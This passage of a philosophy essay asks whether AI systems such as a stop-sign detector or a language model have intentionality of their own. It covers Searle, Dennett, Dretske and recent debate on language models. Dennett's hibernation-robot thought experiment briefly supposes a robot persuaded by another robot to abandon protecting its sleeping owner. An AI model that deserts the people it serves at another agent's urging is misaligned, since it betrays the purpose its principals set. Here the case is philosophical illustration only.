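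The agreement may also be smaller than it seemed. Landau and Keren discuss a 2026 reanalysis by Gröger and colleagues, who proved that larger models have more opportunities to correlate by chance. When they corrected for this, many earlier signs of agreement disappeared, though some similarities remained at a more local level. Landau and Keren recommend studying what a state does within a particular task, which would bring the research closer to Harding's kind of test.

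### The standard that the tests leave open

If every test on the stop-sign detector has gone as described, the engineer knows that it responds to red octagons and that it has information about the letters but doesn't use it. She can rule out "sign that reads STOP", "anything red" and "anything octagonal" as the feature that drives the output. She has also made good progress in identifying Cappelen and Dever's structural property S.

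She has not ruled out "stop sign" as the content. Being a stop sign affects the detector only through visible features, so she could not have tested for it separately by editing photographs, and supporters of either content can accept all her results.

The results affect each rule for fixing content differently. If designers and users decide the content, the results explain why the detector makes mistakes but don't affect what counts as one. On a Neander-style rule, they nearly settle that the content is "red octagon". A Millikan-style rule also requires studying the brakes or the counting program and why people kept them. Bickhard's verdict stays the same, because none of the tests has found a check that the detector itself performs. The engineer can now predict that the detector will fire at the next red octagonal shop sign, but she needs one of these rules to count that firing as an error.

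## Deciding whether the content is the system's own

Suppose the engineer adopts a Neander-style rule and reports that the detector's firing means "red octagon". A colleague may object that this meaning is hers, not the detector's, since the network only turns numbers into other numbers. If he is right, the detector has at most derived intentionality, whichever rule she uses. Searle gave the best-known argument for this view.

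### The Chinese Room

In *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, Searle (1980) replies to researchers who thought that a suitably programmed computer could literally understand a story. He imagines himself locked in a room with boxes of Chinese writing and a rule book in English. He knows no Chinese. People outside pass in Chinese symbols, and the rules tell him which symbols to pass back, identifying each one only by its shape. Unknown to him, they call his symbols "answers" to their "questions". The rules are so good that his answers look like a native speaker's. He does everything a computer does when it runs such a program, yet he understands no Chinese.

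The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* sets out the core of this as a short argument:

1. If running the right program is enough for understanding Chinese, then anything that runs it understands Chinese.
2. Searle could run it without understanding Chinese.
3. So running the program is not enough.

Searle also argued more broadly that no program is enough for a mind. A program specifies only what to do with symbols of certain shapes, which is syntax. Minds have content, which is semantics, and syntax is not enough for semantics. He argued that any intentionality a computer seems to have really belongs to its programmers and users.

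A clerk could run the stop-sign detector by hand. She receives 1,000 sheets of pixel values, multiplies and adds as her rule book tells her, and writes "1" on 493 of them. She doesn't know that the numbers come from photographs. By the road authority's standard, she classifies 109 of the sheets wrongly, although her arithmetic is perfect. Her ignorance shows that doing the sums isn't enough to understand road signs. But it is weak evidence that a "1" isn't about stop signs, because nobody who thinks the detector has content expects the person doing its sums to know what that content is.

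In *The Rediscovery of the Mind* (1992), Searle divided talk of intentionality into three kinds. A thirsty man's desire to drink has intrinsic intentionality, because it is about drinking however anyone interprets it. The French sentence "J'ai soif" has derived intentionality, because French speakers use it to say that they are thirsty. A lawn described as "thirsty" has only "as if" intentionality, because it has no desires and the description is figurative. By this division, the words "stop sign" on the detector's screen have derived intentionality. The hidden unit for red is closer to the lawn's case, because nobody assigned a meaning to its activity.

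### Whether the system or a robot could understand

Many critics accept that the man in Searle's Chinese room understands no Chinese but think the whole system of man, rule book and notes does. Searle answers that the man could memorise the rules, do everything in his head and leave the room. He would then be the whole system and still understand no Chinese.

The philosopher John Haugeland replied in 2002 that this tests the wrong mind. If running the program creates a mind, Searle is only the mechanism that runs it, and his ignorance is irrelevant. David Cole supports this with questions the room would have to answer, such as "How tall are you?" and "What did you have for breakfast?" The answers in Chinese would not be Searle's, and his beliefs and memories would play no part in producing them. If anyone understands the conversation, it is someone else. This shows a gap in Searle's argument,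 but it isn't evidence that such a person exists.

Other critics accept that a computer shut in a room understands nothing, and propose putting it in a robot with cameras and limbs. Its symbols would then be causally connected to things such as hamburgers. Searle replies that he could sit inside the robot too. Some of the symbols he received would come from a camera, and some of those he sent out would move an arm, but he wouldn't know this and would understand no more than before.

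Fodor objected in 1980 that Searle had shown only that a connection running through a man in the robot's head is the wrong kind, and that other connections might give the symbols meaning. Searle's reply is also a much stronger argument against understanding than against content. If the clerk's sheets come from a camera on a car and her "1" works the brakes, she understands no more than before, but on a causal or historical theory her ignorance does not affect what the "1" is about.

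Searle also considers a program that simulates every nerve cell in a Chinese speaker's brain. He imagines a man producing the same pattern by opening and closing valves in a set of water pipes, and finds it absurd to say that the man and the pipes together understand Chinese. In his view, the simulation copies the pattern of the brain's activity but not its causal powers, just as a simulated rainstorm leaves nobody wet. He doesn't say which causal powers matter, but he accepts that an artificial machine with the right ones could think, and he leaves it to science to find out whether those powers require neurons.

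### Whether computation depends on an observer

*Searle, Syntax, and Observer Relativity* (1996) explains that Searle first claimed that a machine's symbols don't determine their own meaning, and later questioned whether the machine has symbols at all. According to Texas A&M University-Corpus Christi's *Searle's Argument*, he reasoned that if the same program can run on very different physical systems, an observer can treat anything as running a program, and being a symbol manipulator isn't a physical property. His example was the wall behind him, in which some pattern of moving molecules would match the structure of the word processor WordStar.

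Preston reports that Searle thought a stricter definition of computation that excludes walls would not help, because syntax itself exists only relative to an observer. Whether a state has a certain content doesn't depend on an observer, so computation can never be enough for content.

A single electronic gate shows what is right about this. Its output voltage is high only when both input voltages are high.

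| Input voltages | Output voltage | If high counts as 1 | If low counts as 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| low, low | low | 0, 0 → 0 | 1, 1 → 1 |
| low, high | low | 0, 1 → 0 | 1, 0 → 1 |
| high, low | low | 1, 0 → 0 | 0, 1 → 1 |
| high, high | high | 1, 1 → 1 | 0, 0 → 0 |

If high counts as 1, the gate computes "and". If low counts as 1, the same gate computes "or". Physics doesn't decide between them.

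But the choice of labels doesn't affect which inputs produce which voltage. The stop-sign detector separates the same 493 photographs from the other 507 whatever anyone calls its output, and it would have responded differently if a tree had stood in place of a sign. The molecules in Searle's wall don't depend in this way on what somebody "types". Choi (2026), in *A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence*, similarly argues that relabelling a wall's states does not make it respond differently to different inputs. Dretske's and Neander's theories of content appeal to causes and selection rather than to computation, so they could still be correct even if Searle is right about syntax.

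### When a machine's meaning stops being borrowed

Dennett and Haugeland (1987), in *Intentionality*, describe a line of thought on which no artefact could have content of its own, and call it persuasive but "not really an argument". It starts with an encyclopedia, which contains information only because people made it for their use. If the same data were put into a computer that answers typed questions, a naive user might think she was talking to somebody, but the computer would still be a tool. A chess computer seems more independent, because its goal is to beat the person using it and some of its states are about the positions on the board, yet people gave it that goal. No step in this reasoning shows that a more capable machine would have to be like the encyclopedia.

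Haugeland asked what would make a system's content its own. He noticed that a computer's symbols, unlike printed ones, act on one another without a reader's help and in ways that suit their meanings, much as thoughts do. That activity can't be the whole answer, since a pocket calculator has it too. Haugeland suspected that machines fell short because they had no stake in anything. The trouble with artificial intelligence, he wrote in 1979, was that computers "don't give a damn". The objection to the enactivists' appeal to survival applies here too, since people can think about things in which they have no stake.

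Dretske gave a different answer in his 1985 address *Machines and the Mental*, which Dennett quotes at length. Dretske accepts that he lacks many specialised skills and is no less a rational agent for it, but he says computers "lack something that is essential", access to what their symbols mean. If a symbol's meaning depends on people's purposes, that meaning has no effect on what the machine does with the symbol. The detector seems to confirm this, since the car brakes exactly as before if the engineers rename its output "lamp 4".

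Dennett thinks Dretske has confused what a state means to a system with the system's ability to recognise that meaning. A newly hatched cuckoo pushes the other eggs out of the nest without knowing that they would become rivals for food. Its behaviour still has a reason, which concerns the cuckoo's own interests.

Dretske told Dennett that people could build an artefact that acquired original intentionality, but not one that had it from the start. It would have to learn, so that its states gained their functions from its own interactions with the world rather than having an engineer assign them. This gives a trained classifier a better claim to original intentionality than the programs of 1985, whose programmers wrote the rules by hand. How much better depends on whether training on somebody else's labels counts as the classifier's own interaction with the world.

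Dennett asks why only learning should be able to give a state a meaning of its own. Natural selection also works by trial and error, over the life of a species. If learning can give a state such a meaning, selection should be able to do the same for states an animal has from birth.

### Dennett's hibernation robot

To attack the idea that artefacts have only derived intentionality, Dennett asks the reader to imagine wanting to see the 25th century. The only way to live that long is to sleep in a capsule until 2401. The capsule will need energy and protection for more than 400 years, and the sleeper can't rely on her descendants to look after it.

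Dennett's sleeper could build a fixed installation for her capsule in a place with plenty of sunlight and water, but it couldn't move if somebody decided to run a freeway through the site. She could instead put the capsule inside a giant robot that moves away from danger and looks for new sources of energy. Dennett compares the installation to the strategy of plants and the robot to that of animals, and his sleeper chooses the robot.

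Since she will be unconscious, she can't guide it. The robot has to recognise energy sources and threats and make its own plans as conditions change. To save effort, she makes its powers of discrimination only as fine as it will probably need. Other people may have built robots for the same purpose, so hers may have to compete with them for fuel and water and calculate when an alliance is worth the risk. It will set itself subsidiary goals, some of which may take a century to pursue, and some of which may be mistakes. Another robot might even persuade it to give up protecting her and serve some other cause. It will also monitor its own states and be able to report what it takes them to mean.

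Anyone who holds that no artefact has original intentionality must say that this robot doesn't really plan or see anything, and that all its apparent thoughts get their content from the sleeper's purpose.

Dennett then points out that people have a similar origin. Richard Dawkins described animals, including humans, as "survival machines" for their genes. Human brains exist because they helped earlier copies of those genes to survive. Yet people can pursue goals that do their genes no good, just as the robot can abandon the sleeper. If the robot's intentionality is derived because its goals first served something else, human intentionality is derived too. If human intentionality is still real, a derived origin doesn't prevent the robot's intentionality from being real.

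Dennett accepts that human intentionality is derived. He says that a shopping list in the head has no more intrinsic intentionality than one on paper, and that if anything has original intentionality, it is natural selection.

### Whether natural selection is a designer

The comparison is weakest at this last point, because the sleeper wanted to survive and chose the robot's parts with that in mind, while genes want nothing. Dennett agrees that they "could not be more stupid" and that they only benefit from a design process that nobody carries out. Natural selection has no foresight and represents nothing, but he thinks it can favour a feature for one reason and not another. Hearts spread because they pumped blood, not because they beat in a pleasing rhythm, and this would be true even if nobody had ever thought about hearts.

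For Searle, this is the figurative talk he calls "as if". He held that Darwin had removed purpose from the explanation of how species arose. A heart causes blood to circulate whether or not anyone is watching, but calling this its function adds a value, such as survival, that comes from the observer. If selection has no real purposes, human thoughts can't have derived their content from such purposes. Dennett himself asks how the literal could depend on the metaphorical. He replies that any chain of derivation has to end, and that it should end in something that represents nothing, because otherwise the source would also need explaining.

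That answers the regress well, but it weakens the case for calling human content "derived". A printed word has derived content because someone with thoughts of her own means something by it. If selection has no thoughts, it can give brain states a history and a standard of success, but it can't give them content the way a speaker gives it to a word. By that definition, human content is original, and selection explains how it arose.

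Fodor's objection was different. In the draft that Dennett discusses, he doubted that explaining error required appeals to evolution and wanted as little "Pop-Darwinian apparatus" as possible. Later, in *What Darwin Got Wrong* (2010), he and Massimo Piattelli-Palmarini argued that selection can't distinguish between traits that always occur together. A breeder can choose one of two such traits because she has it in mind, but nature has no mind. This argument fails for hearts, because an animal would survive if its heart pumped silently but not if it beat without pumping. Pumping and noise therefore differ in their causal effects, and no mind is needed to distinguish them. The argument is more troublesome for content, because a history of selection may support more than one reading, such as "food" and "small, dark, moving thing" in the frog's case.

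Dennett welcomes this result and extends it to people. He imagines a tribe that uses the word "glug" for the explosive gas in its marshes, which has always been methane. A visitor shows them acetylene, another gaseous hydrocarbon, and they call it "glug" too. Nothing in their past use shows whether they meant methane or any gas of that general kind, so Dennett concludes that there is no fact about whether they have made a mistake. Fodor and Searle find this unacceptable, since people seem to know what they mean by their own words. But the tribe could be certain that they meant "glug" and still not know whether acetylene counted.

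The robot example still has force if we set selection aside. Suppose that in 2250 the robot finds a new dam upstream and moves the capsule to higher ground. The sleeper never thought about that dam, so the content of the robot's state can't simply be a copy of hers. She gave the robot a goal, and the rest came from its cameras and its own past mistakes. The example therefore counts against the view that having a designer is enough to make all of a system's content derived. The stop-sign detector is much less independent, because an annotator supplied the correct answer for every photograph it was trained on.

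Dennett's example has little effect on Searle's position, since Searle never held that an artefact couldn't think. He would ask whether the robot has the causal powers of a brain or merely runs a program. Dennett doesn't specify what the robot is made of, because he thinks the material makes no difference.

### Whether a language model's words have meaning

Language models have revived the dispute because they produce sentences that no person composed. Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025) argue in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* that these sentences have no literal meaning, because words have literal meaning on an occasion only if the speaker has certain intentions, and language models can't have them.

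For the first premise, they imagine Sita, who sees something stuck in a window, mistakes it for the flying animal and says, "A bat is stuck in the window." Everyone else can see that it is a cricket bat. Most people would call her statement false, even though it would be true if "bat" meant a cricket bat, so her intention must have fixed what the word meant. When a model produces the same sentence, there is no such intention to fix the word's meaning.

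Matthew Mandelkern and Tal Linzen argued the year before that a speaker needs much less. In a case adapted from theirs, Lucy reads on an unreliable website that Peano proved the incompleteness of arithmetic, and she repeats this to her teacher. Her claim is false, because Gödel proved it. But the claim is still about Peano, even though she knows nothing else about him, because she got the name from a community that uses it for him. A model's training texts contain words with the same history of use, so its words could refer in the same way.

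Hattiangadi and Schoubye answer with Kripke's requirement that a speaker intend to use a name as others do. Someone who hears "Napoleon" and gives the name to a pet aardvark is no longer talking about the emperor. However, the owner's new intention is what breaks the link between the name and the emperor, so the case doesn't show that the link also fails when a speaker has no particular intention either way.

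Their second premise rests partly on how models process text. A model first splits text into pieces and replaces each piece with a number, so "bat" gets the same number in a sentence about caves as in one about cricket. But later layers combine each piece with its surroundings, so the internal state for "bat" can differ between the two sentences. Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026), in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, report strong evidence that models' internal states carry information about the meaning of their input as well as its grammar. They add that this doesn't show a model uses the information in the right way.

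Hattiangadi and Schoubye also imagine a community whose language has the same grammar as English but entirely different meanings. If its texts were statistically identical to English texts, a model trained on them would have the same weights and outputs as a model trained on English. As with Ann's and Ben's networks, a defender of a historical theory can accept this and still hold that the two models differ in content, because their training texts have different histories.

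If a model's outputs are meaningless, we need to explain why people learn so much from them. Hattiangadi and Schoubye compare the outputs to an ant's trail that happens to look like a sentence. A reader can pretend that a competent speaker wrote the trail, and pretending the same of a model's output often leads her to true beliefs. Hattiangadi and Schoubye accept that a photocopy of a book has real meaning, because it preserves what the author meant. The stop-sign detector's printed words are closer to the photocopy than to the trail, because engineers chose them for this use.

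Jumbly Grindrod reaches the opposite conclusion by applying Millikan's theory to language models. In Freire and colleagues' summary of his argument, a word performs its function by corresponding to some state of affairs. A model produces words by relying on a correspondence between its internal states and the world, so he concludes that its words have this "linguistic intentionality". Freire and colleagues point out that the argument, even if correct, gives no reason to attribute a mind to the model, which limits what it proves but is not an objection to it.

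Cappelen and Dever go much further in *Going Whole Hog* (2025). They start from what models plainly seem to do, such as answering questions and making suggestions, rather than from their architecture or a theory of mind. They argue that answering a question requires knowledge, knowledge requires belief, and so on, and conclude that models have the full range of mental states. These links are plausible for people, but a critic will deny that models answer questions in the first place. On her view, a model only produces text that would be an answer if a person wrote it.

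### Thermometers, sampling and transition functions

Sceptics are again comparing models to thermometers. Keshet (2026), in *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing*, says that a display of "22°C" seems to be about the temperature only because people read it that way. If the display is wrong, the thermometer is malfunctioning, not mistaken. He thinks the same holds for language models. He argues that moral responsibility requires an agent that can commit itself to an action and recognise the action as its own. This requires intrinsic intentionality, which he says models lack because training teaches them only statistical patterns in text.

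A system can give a wrong output without malfunctioning or being mistaken. A working thermometer hung in the sun may show 35°C when the air is at 22°C. Likewise, the stop-sign detector wasn't broken when it fired at 96 shop signs. We can't tell from Keshet's contrast which standard makes such cases errors.

A model computes a probability for each possible next word and usually picks one at random according to those probabilities. Keshet rightly says that randomness isn't choice, but this bears on whether a model is the author of its answers, not on whether the answers have content. If engineers set the model always to pick the most probable word, the randomness disappears and the dispute about what its words mean remains.

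Choi rejects the distinction between original and derived intentionality for people and machines alike. He defines a system's intelligence density as

I = log N / C

where N is the number of independent outputs it can produce and C is the length of its complete description. A multiplication table with 100 entries of 7 bits each has a density of log₂ 100 / 700, or about 0.01, and covering larger numbers requires a longer table. A short method for multiplying covers numbers of any length, so N grows while C stays fixed. Choi says that such a system knows its domain. He identifies intentionality with the existence of the fixed rule that makes this possible, which he calls a transition function, whether it is in a brain or a chip.

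The detector scores low on this measure. It has only two outputs, so log₂ N is 1. If it has a million weights of 16 bits each, its density is at most 1/16,000,000, and the density doesn't rise with the number of photographs it can sort. Judged one photograph at a time, it has no knowledge and therefore no intentionality, while a language model might have a great deal. It is odd that whether a state is about something should depend on how many other outputs the system can produce.

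Choi's proposal also doesn't remove the designer. He holds that correctness is always relative to a specified domain, and that a system's arrangement has meaning only together with that domain. Somebody therefore has to say whether the detector's domain is stop signs, where it is right 89.1% of the time, or red octagons, where it is right 98.3%. Choi applies this to people as well, so his rule is at least consistent. But he treats borrowed standards as normal and doesn't show how a system could do without them.

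### Content, understanding and consciousness

Much of this dispute runs together three claims about a system:

- It has content of its own if its states are about something without anyone's having to interpret them.
- It understands if it grasps that content, for instance by drawing conclusions from it and recognising when it doesn't apply.
- It is conscious if there is something it is like to be that system.

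A system could satisfy one of these without the others. On Millikan's and Dretske's theories, a bacterium's magnets can misrepresent even though the bacterium understands nothing. People with blindsight, which is caused by damage to the visual part of the brain, say they see nothing in part of their field of view but can often point to objects there. Something in their brains appears to carry content about the objects without conscious sight. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that a program might understand language without being conscious, or a robot might have consciousness and desires like a dog's without understanding any language.

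Searle ties all three together. The Chinese Room was originally about understanding, but by 2010 he was describing its conclusion in terms of consciousness and intentionality. The encyclopedia notes that the original argument doesn't directly support this change. Searle's further reason for it was that a person can want water without wanting H₂O, although they are the same stuff. He thought that facts about behaviour and nerve cells could never settle which of these a state was about, and that only consciousness could. He concluded that an unconscious state has intrinsic content only if it could become conscious. On this view, neither "stop sign" nor "red octagon" is the content in a system without consciousness. But it is doubtful that consciousness settles such questions even for people, since the "glug" speakers are fully conscious.

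Other authors connect consciousness to meaning or understanding in different ways. The cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad links understanding to feeling, and thinks that feeling requires sensory contact with the world. Keshet's definition requires a subject, because it counts intentionality as intrinsic only if the state has meaning for whoever is in it. It follows almost at once that the detector lacks intrinsic intentionality, and that the frog does too if frogs have no point of view. Integrated information theory goes furthest and identifies meaning with experience. Choi, by contrast, leaves consciousness aside and distinguishes knowing a domain from understanding it, which for him is the ability to build or change the rule by which one knows it.

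The differences matter most for moral status, which is whether a system's own interests deserve consideration. Freire and colleagues distinguish moral status from moral agency, the capacity to act for moral reasons and bear responsibility. Content alone implies neither. If the detector's firing really means "red octagon", it was wrong 17 times, but those errors did not harm it, and retraining it wrongs nobody.

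Understanding matters mainly for agency. Somebody who can't grasp what she is doing, or why it might be wrong, can't properly be blamed for it. Keshet concludes that responsibility for a model's output remains with the people who design, deploy and use it. A system that understood a great deal might be responsible for its actions and still have no welfare to protect. Some philosophers, however, think that having goals of one's own is enough for moral status, even without experience.

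Consciousness has the most direct connection with moral status, because a conscious system might be able to suffer. Freire and colleagues cite a 2020 survey, conducted before the present generation of language models, in which 3.39% of professional philosophers accepted or leaned towards the view that AI systems of the time were conscious, and 82.42% rejected or leaned against it. In a later survey, the median AI researcher gave a 1% chance that systems with subjective experience existed in 2024, 25% that they would by 2034 and 70% by 2100.

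Showing that a unit represents red octagons gives no reason to revise those figures. Even someone who accepts Searle's link between content and consciousness would start from the premise that the detector is not conscious and conclude that the unit represents nothing.
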